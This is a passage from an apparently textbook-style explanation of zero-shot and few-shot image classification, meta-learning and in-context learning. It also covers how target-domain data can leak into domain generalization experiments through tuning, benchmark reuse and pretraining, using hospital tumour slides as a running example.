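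When both the classes and the domain change, the name of a setting can omit part of it. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to recognize new classes in a new image style without any images from source domains. Its method prepares a set of artificial "style words", picks the one that best fits each test image, and adjusts it on that image before classifying. In the textbook's terms, this combines zero-shot learning with test-time training, but the title doesn't mention the test-time adaptation.

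### Why images alone cannot define a task

Suppose a model sorts D's unlabelled patches perfectly into four equal groups, one for each type of tumour. There are still 24 ways to match the groups with the four names. A random matching gets one of the four groups right on average, so the expected accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing each patch's type at random. One labelled patch from each group would raise it to 100%.

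Real patches are harder because the grouping is also unknown. As with the coloured shapes, the images don't show which property matters. That information can take several forms:

- a written instruction, or just the names of the classes
- a list of attributes for each class, such as the size and shape of its cells
- a few labelled examples
- pairs of input and output images, if the answer is itself an image, such as an outline of the tumour
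- rewards, if the model learns by acting

In the textbook's definition of zero-shot learning, developers have no information about the task. This is possible because the task description can arrive during deployment, together with the images.

### Classifying from a description with CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known method of this kind. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned images made the embedding of each image more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and is 1 when the directions are identical. Even an image and its own caption usually score far below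 1, so a caption's score is useful only in comparison with the scores of other captions.

Developers can then build a classifier without any labelled images:

1. Put each class name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", and compute the phrase's embedding $T_k$.
2. Compute the embedding $I$ of the new image.
3. Turn the similarities into probabilities, using a scale $s$ that CLIP learned in training:

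$$p(k\mid I)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(I,T_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\cos(I,T_j)\big)}.$$

If $s$ is 100 and an image has similarities of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", the scores are 28 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. Adding another class requires writing a phrase for it but no training.

Averaged over many datasets, zero-shot CLIP, given only a phrase for each class, was as accurate as a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features with four labelled examples per class. A phrase can replace several examples because it specifies the class directly, whereas a single labelled photograph of a dog on a sofa leaves open whether the label refers to the dog, the sofa or the living room.

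The phrase helps only if training has connected it to the right visual details. CLIP did poorly at detecting tumours in lymph nodes, the same kind of tissue as in the hospital benchmark, probably because few captions on the internet describe tissue the way a pathologist would. If a team compares several phrasings on labelled patches and keeps the best one, it has used labels, so the result is not strictly zero-shot.

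### Linear probes and fine-tuning

Five labelled patches of each of the four types give the developers 20 examples, which papers call 4-way 5-shot learning.

A linear probe is the simplest way to use the 20 examples. The developers leave a pretrained network unchanged, compute an embedding of each patch, and train only a linear classifier on the embeddings. If an embedding has 512 numbers, the classifier has 4 × 513 = 2,052 weights, far more than 20 examples can determine. Many classifiers will fit all 20 perfectly, so training should favour small weights.

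Fine-tuning replaces the output layer with one for the new classes and continues training some or all of the network. The network can then learn features it lacked after pretraining, but it can also more easily memorize 20 patches along with their stains.

### Prototypes

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, avoid training a classifier on the new examples. They represent each class $k$ by its prototype $c_k$, the average embedding of its examples, and compare a new image's embedding $z$ with every prototype:

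$$p(k\mid z)=\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Suppose the examples of class one have embeddings (1,0) and (3,0), those of class two have (0,2) and (0,4), and the new image has (2,1). The prototypes are

$$c_1=\frac{(1,0)+(3,0)}{2}=(2,0),\qquad c_2=\frac{(0,2)+(0,4)}{2}=(0,3).$$

The squared distances from the new image are

$$(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2=1,\qquad (2-0)^2+(1-3)^2=8,$$

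so the probability of class one is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-8})$, or 99.9%.

If the domain also changes, it matters where the labelled examples come from. Suppose D's stain adds (−2,2) to every embedding. The new image moves to (0,3), which is the prototype of class two, so the model misclassifies it. If the labelled examples also come from D, the prototypes move to (0,2) and (−2,5), the squared distances are still 1 and 8, and the model classifies the image correctly. Real stains don't shift all embeddings equally, but the example still gives a good reason to label patches from D.

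Prototypical networks depend on an embedding in which examples of the same class lie close together, even for classes that weren't in training. Snell and colleagues train the embedding network in episodes, which are small imitations of the final problem. In each episode, they pick some of the training classes at random, compute a prototype for each from a few examples, and use the prototypes to classify other examples of the same classes. They then adjust the network to reduce the errors. This is meta-learning because the network is trained on the task of learning new classes from few examples.

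*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* trained on 64 classes from *mini*ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and tested on 20 others. With five classes at a time and five examples of each, prototypes reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for nearest-neighbour classification on the features of an ordinary classifier. With one example of each class, the scores were 49.4% and 28.9%. Training episodes with 20 or 30 classes worked better than episodes with five, even though the test had only five, perhaps because harder training tasks force the network to make finer distinctions.

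Prototypes also work without examples. Snell and colleagues replaced the average of the examples' embeddings with an embedding of each class's description and used it to recognize bird species. CLIP similarly uses the embedding of a phrase as the prototype.

### MAML

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looks for initial weights $\theta$ from which a little ordinary training on a new task gives good results. It repeats three steps on a batch of training tasks:

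1. For each task $i$, take $K$ examples and make a temporary copy of the weights with one training step: $\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$.
2. Measure the loss of each copy on other examples of its task.
3. Change the initial weights $\theta$ to reduce the sum of these losses, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$.

When a new task arrives, the developers perform only the first step, possibly several times. The third step requires differentiating through a gradient, which slows training.

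A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how this differs from ordinary pretraining on the same tasks. Let the losses of two tasks be $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$, and let $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

| Initial weight | Total loss before the step | Weights after one step on each task | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from ordinary training on both tasks | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
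| 0, from MAML | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 and 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

MAML starts from a worse model because one step solves the second task completely from any starting point. If both losses had the same curvature, the two methods would choose the same weight and MAML would have no advantage.

A prototype is the average of a class's examples, so prototypes only work for classification, whereas MAML works with any model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict a number or control a robot. But MAML needs many training tasks, and a hospital supplier with only two earlier tasks, such as spotting dividing cells and telling fat from muscle, has too few.

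### In-context learning, and when the examples arrive

Since 2020, many users have supplied examples in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the language model GPT-3 an instruction and usually 10 to 100 solved examples, followed by a new question. GPT-3 answered by continuing the text, with no change to its weights. In this method, called in-context learning, the examples affect the answer only as part of the input and have no effect on the next conversation. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more.

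Brown and colleagues describe pretraining a language model and then prompting it with a new task as meta-learning. Pretraining on varied text corresponds to MAML's slow search for good initial weights, and reading the prompt corresponds to the quick adaptation to a new task. They leave open whether the model learns the task from the prompt or recognizes it from its training.

The textbook places the $K$ examples in development, but examples in a prompt arrive in deployment, so a reader can't tell from "few-shot" alone when the examples become available. "Zero-shot" has been ambiguous too. Brown and colleagues note that it sometimes meant only that the weights don't change, even when the prompt contained examples.

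Prototypes fit either description. The developers could compute the four prototypes before release, or D could compute them a year later from 20 of its own patches, without changing the network. So it is best to record when the examples arrive and whether they change any weights.

The timing also determines what anyone can test. If D fixes a prompt with 20 labelled patches, measures its accuracy and then uses it for every patient, the examples are in practice development data, even though no weights have changed. If each pathologist picks new examples every morning, nobody has tested the resulting classifiers.

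### Does meta-learning beat good pretraining?

Meta-learning looked much better than ordinary features in the *mini*ImageNet results, but the baseline was weak. Later studies trained the baseline more carefully. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) cites several in which a pretrained network with fixed embeddings outperformed many sophisticated meta-learning algorithms. Fine-tuning a pretrained network without episodes dominated a 2021 competition on few-shot image classification, according to *Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* (2022).

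Many of these comparisons also used different networks or amounts of training for the two methods. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* used the same architecture and optimizer for both and trained every model until it stopped improving. Pretraining was better on average when the tasks in a dataset were similar, and MAML was better when they were diverse. This is plausible, since one set of features can work well for similar tasks without further changes.

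Results also conflict on whether meta-learning or fine-tuning works better when the domain changes. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning beat meta-learning under domain shift, but reports the opposite for its own meta-learning method, which trains on varied, artificially altered features. After training on *mini*ImageNet, this method beat fine-tuning on birds, cars, places and plants, with either one or five examples per class. Both methods used the same training data and 50 rounds of fine-tuning on the new examples, so meta-learning was added to fine-tuning rather than replacing it.

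Combining the methods is now common. In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) first trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes and then continued training it on episodes. The result was competitive with the best methods of the time. *Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes adding a third stage, fine-tuning on the new class's examples, and notes that such combinations take more resources to train.

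For the hospitals, a strong pretrained network with a linear probe or prototypes is the sensible baseline. Meta-learning is worth trying if the supplier has dozens of varied tissue tasks and expects to keep adding new ones. (If one model must retain them all, forgetting becomes a problem as well.)

### How recent models handle unfamiliar tasks

Large models can use examples in a prompt to choose between abilities they already have, but recent experiments give less reason to expect them to acquire a new one. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text on edited pictures. For example, when shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs were visible, models often answered two, the usual number for a bird.

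Sixteen solved examples raised accuracy in all five model families, from 69.9% to 79.6% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 44.1% to 74.5% for Qwen3.5 27B. The tasks also covered colours, shapes, directions and positions. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on edited pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped equally on both kinds of picture.

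Wang and colleagues explain this as a shift from recalling the usual number of legs to counting them. Suppose the odds initially favour recall by 9 to 1. If each example is ten times as likely under counting, two examples change the odds to 9 to 100, and the model will nearly always count. The explanation is supported by a test without examples, in which hiding the parts of the image that the model had encoded as "peacock" or a similar animal also raised accuracy, from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B.

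The examples helped much less when the model couldn't count reliably. With 8 to 16 simple shapes in each picture, the gains were erratic, and for 10 and 15 shapes accuracy was lower than without examples. A hospital would probably find the same with tumour types. Examples in a prompt may stop a model from always naming the most common type, but they probably won't help it distinguish cells it can't already tell apart.

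Smaller models built specifically to learn image tasks from examples have a similar limit. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei et al., 2026) tested six of them by giving each one an input image with the desired output, then a new input. Across 106 combinations of task and dataset, most models fell back on tasks from their training. When asked to remove noise from dark medical images, Painter brightened them instead, because it had learned to brighten dark photographs. None of the six could reliably rotate an image by 90 degrees. The best model overall, SD-VICL, was not trained for in-context learning and directly links matching parts of the example and the new image. It scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tracing cracks in concrete, and the next best model scored 0.29.

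Fine-tuning and in-context learning are hard to compare fairly on natural language, because a model may have seen the test material in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore invented artificial languages with exact grammars. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 correct strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and checked whether the models assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to incorrect ones. Fine-tuning did better on the language the examples came from. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the original. In-context learning also varied a lot between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

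These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones did better at in-context learning, so today's best models may narrow the gap. In the same study, fine-tuning still did better than in-context learning under a distribution shift on MNLI, a natural language dataset, so the tie on artificial languages may not hold for clinical text.

### Choosing between a description, a few labels and many

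D needs labelled patches for testing whichever option it chooses, because even zero-shot learning removes the need for labels only in training. If the patches are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for the overall accuracy and 19 for the accuracy on each type, with 50 test patches of each of the four types. No test patch should be used in a prompt or to compute a prototype.

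A description takes the least effort to provide, so it is worth testing first. It is most likely to work when the classes have common names and visible differences, and when the model's pretraining covered similar images. It may be the only option for a rare disease. For example, if a type makes up 1% of tumours, D would have to check about 500 tumours on average to find five examples. General-purpose CLIP is weak on lymph nodes, so D should look for a model pretrained on tissue images and pathologists' reports.

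Labeling a few examples makes sense when pathologists can recognize a type more easily than they can describe it. Five patches from five patients are much better than five from one slide, because that slide's stain and tissue would become part of the prototype. The random error of a prototype is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent examples, so going from 5 to 20 per type halves it. D should repeat the test with several different sets of five, since a method can look good on a single set by chance.

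To decide whether to label more patches, D can train a linear probe on 5, 10, 20 and 40 patches per type and plot its accuracy on the test patches. If accuracy is still rising at 40, more labels are likely to help. If it has levelled off too low, the pretrained features probably don't separate the types, and adding examples to a probe, a prototype or a prompt won't fix that. D then needs either a better pretrained network or enough labelled patches, in the hundreds or thousands, to fine-tune its whole current network.

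## How to check whether deployment data leaked into development

An accuracy of 85% at hospital D counts as domain generalization only if nothing from D influenced the model before the test. Mucsányi and colleagues say information leakage occurs when developers get access to information that should be available only at deployment. They compare development to a closed physical system. Whatever the model can do at D has to come from the data, annotations, built-in assumptions and expertise that the developers put in. If the listed inputs can't explain a result, the list is probably incomplete.

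### The audit

Someone reading a paper or running an evaluation can make five lists and compare them with the claimed setting.

| What to list | Easily overlooked | Conflicts with domain generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Data behind pretrained weights, near-copies of test images | Any images from D |
| Labels | A few labelled slides from D, meant only for a quick check | Any labels from D |
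| Domain labels | Training batches that each come from one hospital | Nothing, but a method that uses them can't claim to work without them |
| Tuning decisions | The saved checkpoint, the random seed, the range of hyperparameters searched | Any choice based on results at D |
| Published scores | Picking a method because it leads a benchmark that includes D | Any score at D that affected a choice |

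A benchmark's design can put near-copies of test data in the training data. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, every domain contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits at a different angle, so a model trains on rotated copies of its test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each domain its own digits to prevent this.

The training code often contains more information about tuning than the paper does. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, measures accuracy after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. It measures accuracy on the images that researchers usually report as their test set, because the labels of the real test set are not public.

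*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* also warns that someone could use target results to narrow the range of hyperparameters, then run a proper search inside that range, which would hide the leak. Whether a range is acceptable depends on why it was chosen. The same paper changed the range for one method because that method's training loss would not fall, which is acceptable because the training loss is computed without target data.

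The test for each entry is whether the developers could have made the same decision if D had not existed. If the paper doesn't explain a decision, the result may still be sound, but readers can't confirm that it is domain generalization.

### Four routes from hospital D into the model

Mucsányi and colleagues describe four ways in which a domain generalization experiment can leak.

| Route | At hospital D | What the setting becomes |
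|---|---|---|
| Tuning on target labels | The developers choose the learning rate that works best on D's labelled slides | Domain adaptation with labels |
| Looking at target examples | An engineer sees that D's slides are purplish and recolours the training patches to match | Domain adaptation in effect, with a person doing the adapting |
| Training on unlabelled target data | The model matches its features to D's slides | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
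| Choosing by public benchmark scores | The developers pick the settings with the highest published accuracy at D | Domain generalization with a compromised test |

The textbook mentions domain adaptation only for the third route, but its definition allows labelled target data and so also covers the first. Whether it covers the second is less clear, because the slides never enter the training program. They still determine what the model learns, and a team without access to them could not have made the same choice. Domain adaptation would be the wrong name for the fourth route, because the developers have only numbers computed from the slides from D, not the slides themselves.

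A supplier preparing a classifier for hospital D should still use any data D can provide. Leakage becomes a problem when someone compares the classifier's accuracy with that of methods developed without D's data, or expects the same accuracy at hospital E, which provided no data.

### A case study on PACS

The textbook's example of leakage is *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). At each training step, the paper's method, RSC, finds the internal features that the correct answer depends on most, sets them to zero, and trains the network to classify with the rest. This should stop the network from relying on a single easy cue.

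"Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization" developed RSC on PACS, whose four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each domain in turn was the test domain while the network trained on the other three. Four design choices were made one after another, each by keeping the option with the best average accuracy on the test domains. The last three rows below build on the choices above them.

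| Choice | Options | Selected | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features to remove | 3 | Those with the highest gradients | 82.91% |
| Share of features to remove | 6 | 33.3% | 83.95% |
| Share of each batch to alter | 3 | 33.3% | 84.17% |
| Remove by image location, or also by type of feature | 2 | Both | 85.15% |

The final 85.15% then appears as RSC's result in the comparison with other methods, where the ordinary baseline has 79.94%. The last three choices account for 2.2 points of that 5.2-point lead. Some of the 2.2 points may be luck and some may be real improvements on these four domains, but a user without target labels could not have made the choices this way.

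Training never used the test domain's labels, so the leakage came only through tuning. It is hard to notice because comparing variants on the test set looks like an ordinary ablation study, in which researchers change one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Leaving each domain out in turn doesn't prevent this if the same settings must be used for all four, since every domain has then influenced the choice. To avoid the leak, researchers would choose the settings for testing on sketches using only photographs, paintings and cartoons, and might end up with different settings for each test domain.

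Huang and colleagues also tested RSC on three other datasets with the settings they had chosen on PACS. It beat the best earlier result in their tables by 1.3 points on VLCS, 1.9 on Office-Home and 1.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains are better evidence for the method than the PACS results, because choosing settings by their PACS scores could not have fitted them to the other datasets.

Huang and colleagues reported that RSC scored 87.8% on PACS with a larger network, ResNet-50, against 83.3% for their baseline. In an independent test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.2% for RSC with training-domain validation and 85.5% for ordinary training (ERM). Oracle selection raised RSC only to 86.2%, so leakage through hyperparameters probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the published score. The two teams' training procedures also differed. RSC's lead over the baseline disappeared in the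 independent test, and nearly half of that change came from the baseline scoring higher.

Huang and colleagues have apparently not replied to the textbook's criticism. In the closest thing to a reply, they advise users of their code who want the same test results to copy the software, hardware and random seed, or else to tune the parameters a little, for instance with a larger batch size and early stopping. Tuning until the PACS test scores match is oracle selection. The four ResNet-18 models they offer for download average 86.4%, about a point above the paper's five-run average, though a later change to the method may explain the difference.

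*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports a similar ablation on PACS more openly. It gives results under both training-domain validation and oracle selection, and marks the oracle results with an asterisk. But if the researchers chose between variants by comparing the unmarked test scores, they would also have used target data in development. Two of the variants scored 81.7% and 82.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error of the first score.

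### How much too high the best score is

Suppose developers test 20 models on 1,000 labelled patches from D, and every model has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}=1.26\text{ points}.$$

If the models make their errors independently, the scores behave like 20 draws from a normal distribution. The largest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about $1.87\times1.26=2.4$ points too high. The developers would report roughly 82.4% for a model that is no better than the other 19. The excess would be 3.2 points with 100 models, and using four times as many test patches would halve the excess for either number of models.

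Real models tend to make errors on the same images. If a sample happens to contain many difficult patches, all 20 scores fall together, which doesn't help any one model stand out. Only the patches on which one model is right and another wrong can separate them. Let $d$ be the share of such patches for a typical pair of models, and $n$ the number of test patches. If all pairs are equally similar, the excess is about

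$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

| Both right or both wrong | $d$ | Excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of patches (independent errors) | 0.32 | 2.4 points |
| 85% | 0.15 | 1.6 points |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.9 points |

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the predictions of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models from large hyperparameter searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar. This similarity helps explain why popular test sets have remained useful despite repeated use.

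It also matters whether developers see test scores before choosing their models. If they fix $k$ models before seeing any scores, the largest error in those models' scores grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each new model can depend on earlier scores, it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. For example, someone could submit many models that guess at random, keep those that scored above average, and combine their votes. The combined model would score well on this test set but do no better than chance on new data.

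### Luck and real information about the target

Selecting a model on target data can raise its score because the model was lucky with the sample or because it is really better at D. Testing it on a new sample of patches from D would remove the gain from luck but not the gain from being better at D.

In the hospital benchmark, when only the random seed changed, accuracy at the test hospital, D, had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of ten runs would be nearly 10 points above the average. Most of that advantage would remain on new patches from D, because the test set is large and the runs do differ in accuracy there. But nobody could have identified the best run without D's labels, and that run may not be the best at hospital E.

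Fregonara and colleagues measured how much test-set tuning helps when there is no distribution shift. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets. In each run they drew 30 sets of hyperparameters, selected one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two models' test accuracy. Selecting on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every dataset, but the advantage was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10 the two selected models had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. The ranking of architectures barely changed when every architecture was tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues therefore want researchers to report such tuning openly.

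That conclusion doesn't apply to hospital D. Without a shift, the validation and test sets come from the same distribution and mostly favour the same settings, whereas D's labels contain information that slides from A, B and C may lack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz largely removed luck from their oracle by choosing models on 20% of the target data and scoring them on the other 80%. ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets was still 2.1 points higher than with training-domain validation. Nearly all of the gain came from Terra Incognita (6.9 points) and Colored MNIST (6.3 points). PACS gained 1.2 points, and the other four changed by less than half a point.

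Tuning on the target can also change how methods rank, as it did when IRM led ERM on Colored MNIST under oracle selection. So the comparison doesn't fairly show how methods would perform without target data, even if they all have the same access to it.

### Measuring leakage from pretrained weights

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* examines two possible sources of leakage in the standard experiments. One is starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which may resemble the test domain.

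To measure how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining, the researchers compared linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with fine-tuning the whole network. Both used ordinary ERM on the source domains. Linear probing depends more on the pretrained features and less on the source data than fine-tuning does. They argue that if linear probing does at least as well as fine-tuning, the accuracy comes mainly from pretraining.

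With a supervised ResNet-50, linear probing beat fine-tuning on Office-Home (67.9% to 65.5%), nearly matched it on VLCS (76.0% to 77.1%), and did much worse on PACS (67.3% to 85.3%). The PACS result depended on the test domain. Linear probing scored 97.7% on photographs, against 97.4% for fine-tuning, but 45.9% on sketches, against 77.1%. Linear probing usually did relatively better in domains whose images were closer to ImageNet, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of two sets of images in a network's feature space. In four domains examined more closely, freezing more layers also raised test accuracy.

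Replacing ResNet-50 with a smaller network or a vision transformer didn't change the pattern on Office-Home, but using self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, did. With one such method, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored higher, 57.3% to 43.4%.

The experiments show that pretraining matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence of leakage. Linear probing could also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning can damage good general features, and the paper cites theoretical work on this effect. Fine-tuning may do better with self-supervised features only because a linear classifier can't use them as well. For hospital D, leakage is less of a concern with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of everyday photographs, than with one pretrained on tissue images from many hospitals.

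### Measuring leakage from oracle selection

The second source of leakage is choosing hyperparameters by their accuracy on the target domains. The researchers used DomainNet and NICO++, two large image datasets with six domains each. They split each dataset's domains into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as the gain in test accuracy from choosing the model by its test accuracy (the oracle method) instead of by its validation accuracy on the source domains. They then used the oracle method to choose one set of hyperparameters for one, two or three test domains together.

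| Test domains | Leakage with one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Using the same settings for three domains reduced the leakage by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one domain perfectly seldom suit the others as well. The oracle's reported score is the same test score it maximized, so the table's results reflect both luck and real information about the target. The absolute amounts are also small, about a point or less in most groups.

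The paper recommends that researchers compare methods using self-supervised pretraining or random initial weights, and evaluate each trained model on several test domains. It applies these recommendations to ten algorithms on five datasets, except that the three datasets with only four domains still have one test domain at a time.

SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, came first in the old ranking and the new ones. RSC rose from seventh to second with both types of self-supervised pretraining. Fishr fell from third to eighth with ResNet-50 and to sixth with a vision transformer. RSC's rise shows that a method can be good even if an experiment used to test it had data leakage.

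The changes of rank deserve less weight than the paper gives them. With the vision transformer, the algorithms in second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of each other. Some of the old scores came from earlier papers, and the new experiments used fewer hyperparameter trials, so leakage was not the only thing that changed. The paper also reports that rankings from networks trained from scratch agree better with rankings from self-supervised pretraining (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than with rankings from supervised pretraining (0.26). With ten algorithms, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

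### Is a domain generalization benchmark a contradiction?

Mucsányi and colleagues call evaluating domain generalization "contradictory" because the target domain must remain unseen, but measuring accuracy on it requires using its data. They consider this dilemma unavoidable and accept benchmarks as a practical necessity.

Measuring a model with labels from D is different from using them to develop it. Suppose the supplier finishes the classifier, stores a copy that nobody can change, and only then obtains labels from D. The labels can't have influenced the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 1,000 independent patches are enough to estimate its accuracy at D to within 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

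If the supplier changes the model after a disappointing score on D, D has become part of the new version's development. How much this weakens the next estimate depends on how much the developers learned about D. Suppose they submit ten versions, see some response to each, and then submit a final model. If the responses are all they know about D, the number of possible final models is at most the number of possible sequences of responses. A bound that holds for all those models at once gives the following worst-case margins with 1,000 patches.

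| Response to each of ten submissions | Possible final models | Margin for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | ±4.3 points |
| Whether it beat a fixed baseline | $2^{10}$ | ±7.3 |
| Its rank among the ten so far | $10!$ | ±9.7 |
| Its exact score | $1001^{10}$ | ±19.1 |

Real developers do much less damage than the maximum in the last row, because their models are similar and they aren't trying to exploit the test set. Still, the table shows that a target gradually becomes less useful and that the response format matters.

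A single sealed test also measures accuracy only at hospital D, which is weak evidence of accuracy at other hospitals. Publication can bring back selection bias even when every team follows the rules. If 20 teams each test one model once and only the best result is published, that score is still too high.

### Comparing the remedies

The most important remedy is to select models using only development data, because a hospital without labels has no other option. Besides the rules described earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention choosing hyperparameters on the domains of a different dataset. RSC in effect did this in its tests outside PACS. Selection on development data often gives lower scores than oracle selection, but those lower scores are the ones a user can expect to reproduce.

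Testing on several target domains shows how much accuracy varies between them, but it doesn't make those domains unseen. If developers compare enough variants on domains D, E and F, they will eventually fit all three.

Limiting queries to the target data reduces both lucky results and the real information a researcher can gain about the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow their oracle 20 queries per algorithm, but a researcher who counts 50 variants as separate algorithms gets 1,000. A server that keeps the target data hidden and counts submissions by team would be stricter, and Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that it show only rankings.

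Another option is to add random noise to each score before showing it. Methods from differential privacy, which limits what an answer can reveal about individual examples, use noise from a Laplace distribution. According to Mania and colleagues, such methods support quadratically more queries in the worst case than exact scores do. But the noise also makes real differences harder to detect. If it is as large as the sampling error, it raises the standard error of each score by about 40%, which is a serious drawback with a small medical test set. A query limit is still necessary, because someone could submit the same model repeatedly and average out the noise.

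New benchmarks replace those that researchers have used too often. The evidence that Fregonara and colleagues review suggests that leading architectures have not overfitted ImageNet, although Mucsányi and colleagues think they probably have. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the models kept nearly the same ranking, and accuracy fell mostly because the new images differed slightly. These results are reassuring about large in-distribution test sets, but less so about PACS, which has only 9,991 images in four domains.

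Changing the test set makes old and new scores hard to compare. The textbook defends this by comparison with clinical trials, which also use different patients each time and rely on statistical tests. Trials can do this because each one includes its own control group. A new benchmark likewise needs to rerun ERM and the best older methods on the same images as the new method.

A supplier with slides from five hospitals could train on three, select models on the fourth, and leave the fifth untouched for a final test. Before looking at the fifth hospital's slides, the supplier should write down which model it will test, how it will measure accuracy, and what result would stop the release. If the model fails and the supplier improves it, those slides become development data, and the next clean test requires slides from a sixth hospital.

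## What counts as unseen for a pretrained model

A hospital may not be unseen even if the supplier held out its slides for a final test. Suppliers often start from a network that another organization pretrained. If the hospital's slides are public, as the Camelyon17 slides are, that organization may have trained on them without the supplier knowing.

Pretraining is part of development, even when someone else chose the data, because every pretraining example helped shape the model's weights. If pretraining used unlabelled slides from hospital D, the supplier has in effect done unsupervised domain adaptation. This can help a lot, as it did for SwAV in the WILDS 2.0 experiments. If those slides also had labels or captions, a test on D that a paper calls domain generalization is closer to an in-distribution test. Zero-shot tests can have the same problem, because developers may not know how many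 captioned pictures of a supposedly new class the model saw in pretraining.

### Duplicates, domains and tasks

Researchers use the word contamination for three different kinds of overlap between training and test data.

| Contamination | What the training data contain | Example for hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The test examples themselves, or close copies | The patches on which the supplier measures accuracy |
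| Domain | Other examples from the test domain | Older slides from D's laboratory, with the same stain |
| Task | Practice on the kind of question in the test | Captioned pictures of the four tumour types, before a "zero-shot" test on those types |

Deleting duplicates solves only the first problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows this for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with phrases. CLIP recognizes objects in sketches and paintings much better than older networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. An earlier study led by Mayilvahanan removed the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained in the training data, and these came from the same domain as the test images even though they weren't copies.

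### CLIP without drawings

To find out how much those pictures mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a training set without them. They call such pictures renditions and define them by their flat or simplified textures, whereas natural images keep the fine texture of real objects.

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and used a version without near-duplicates that has about 200 million images.
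2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
3. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and likewise for renditions.
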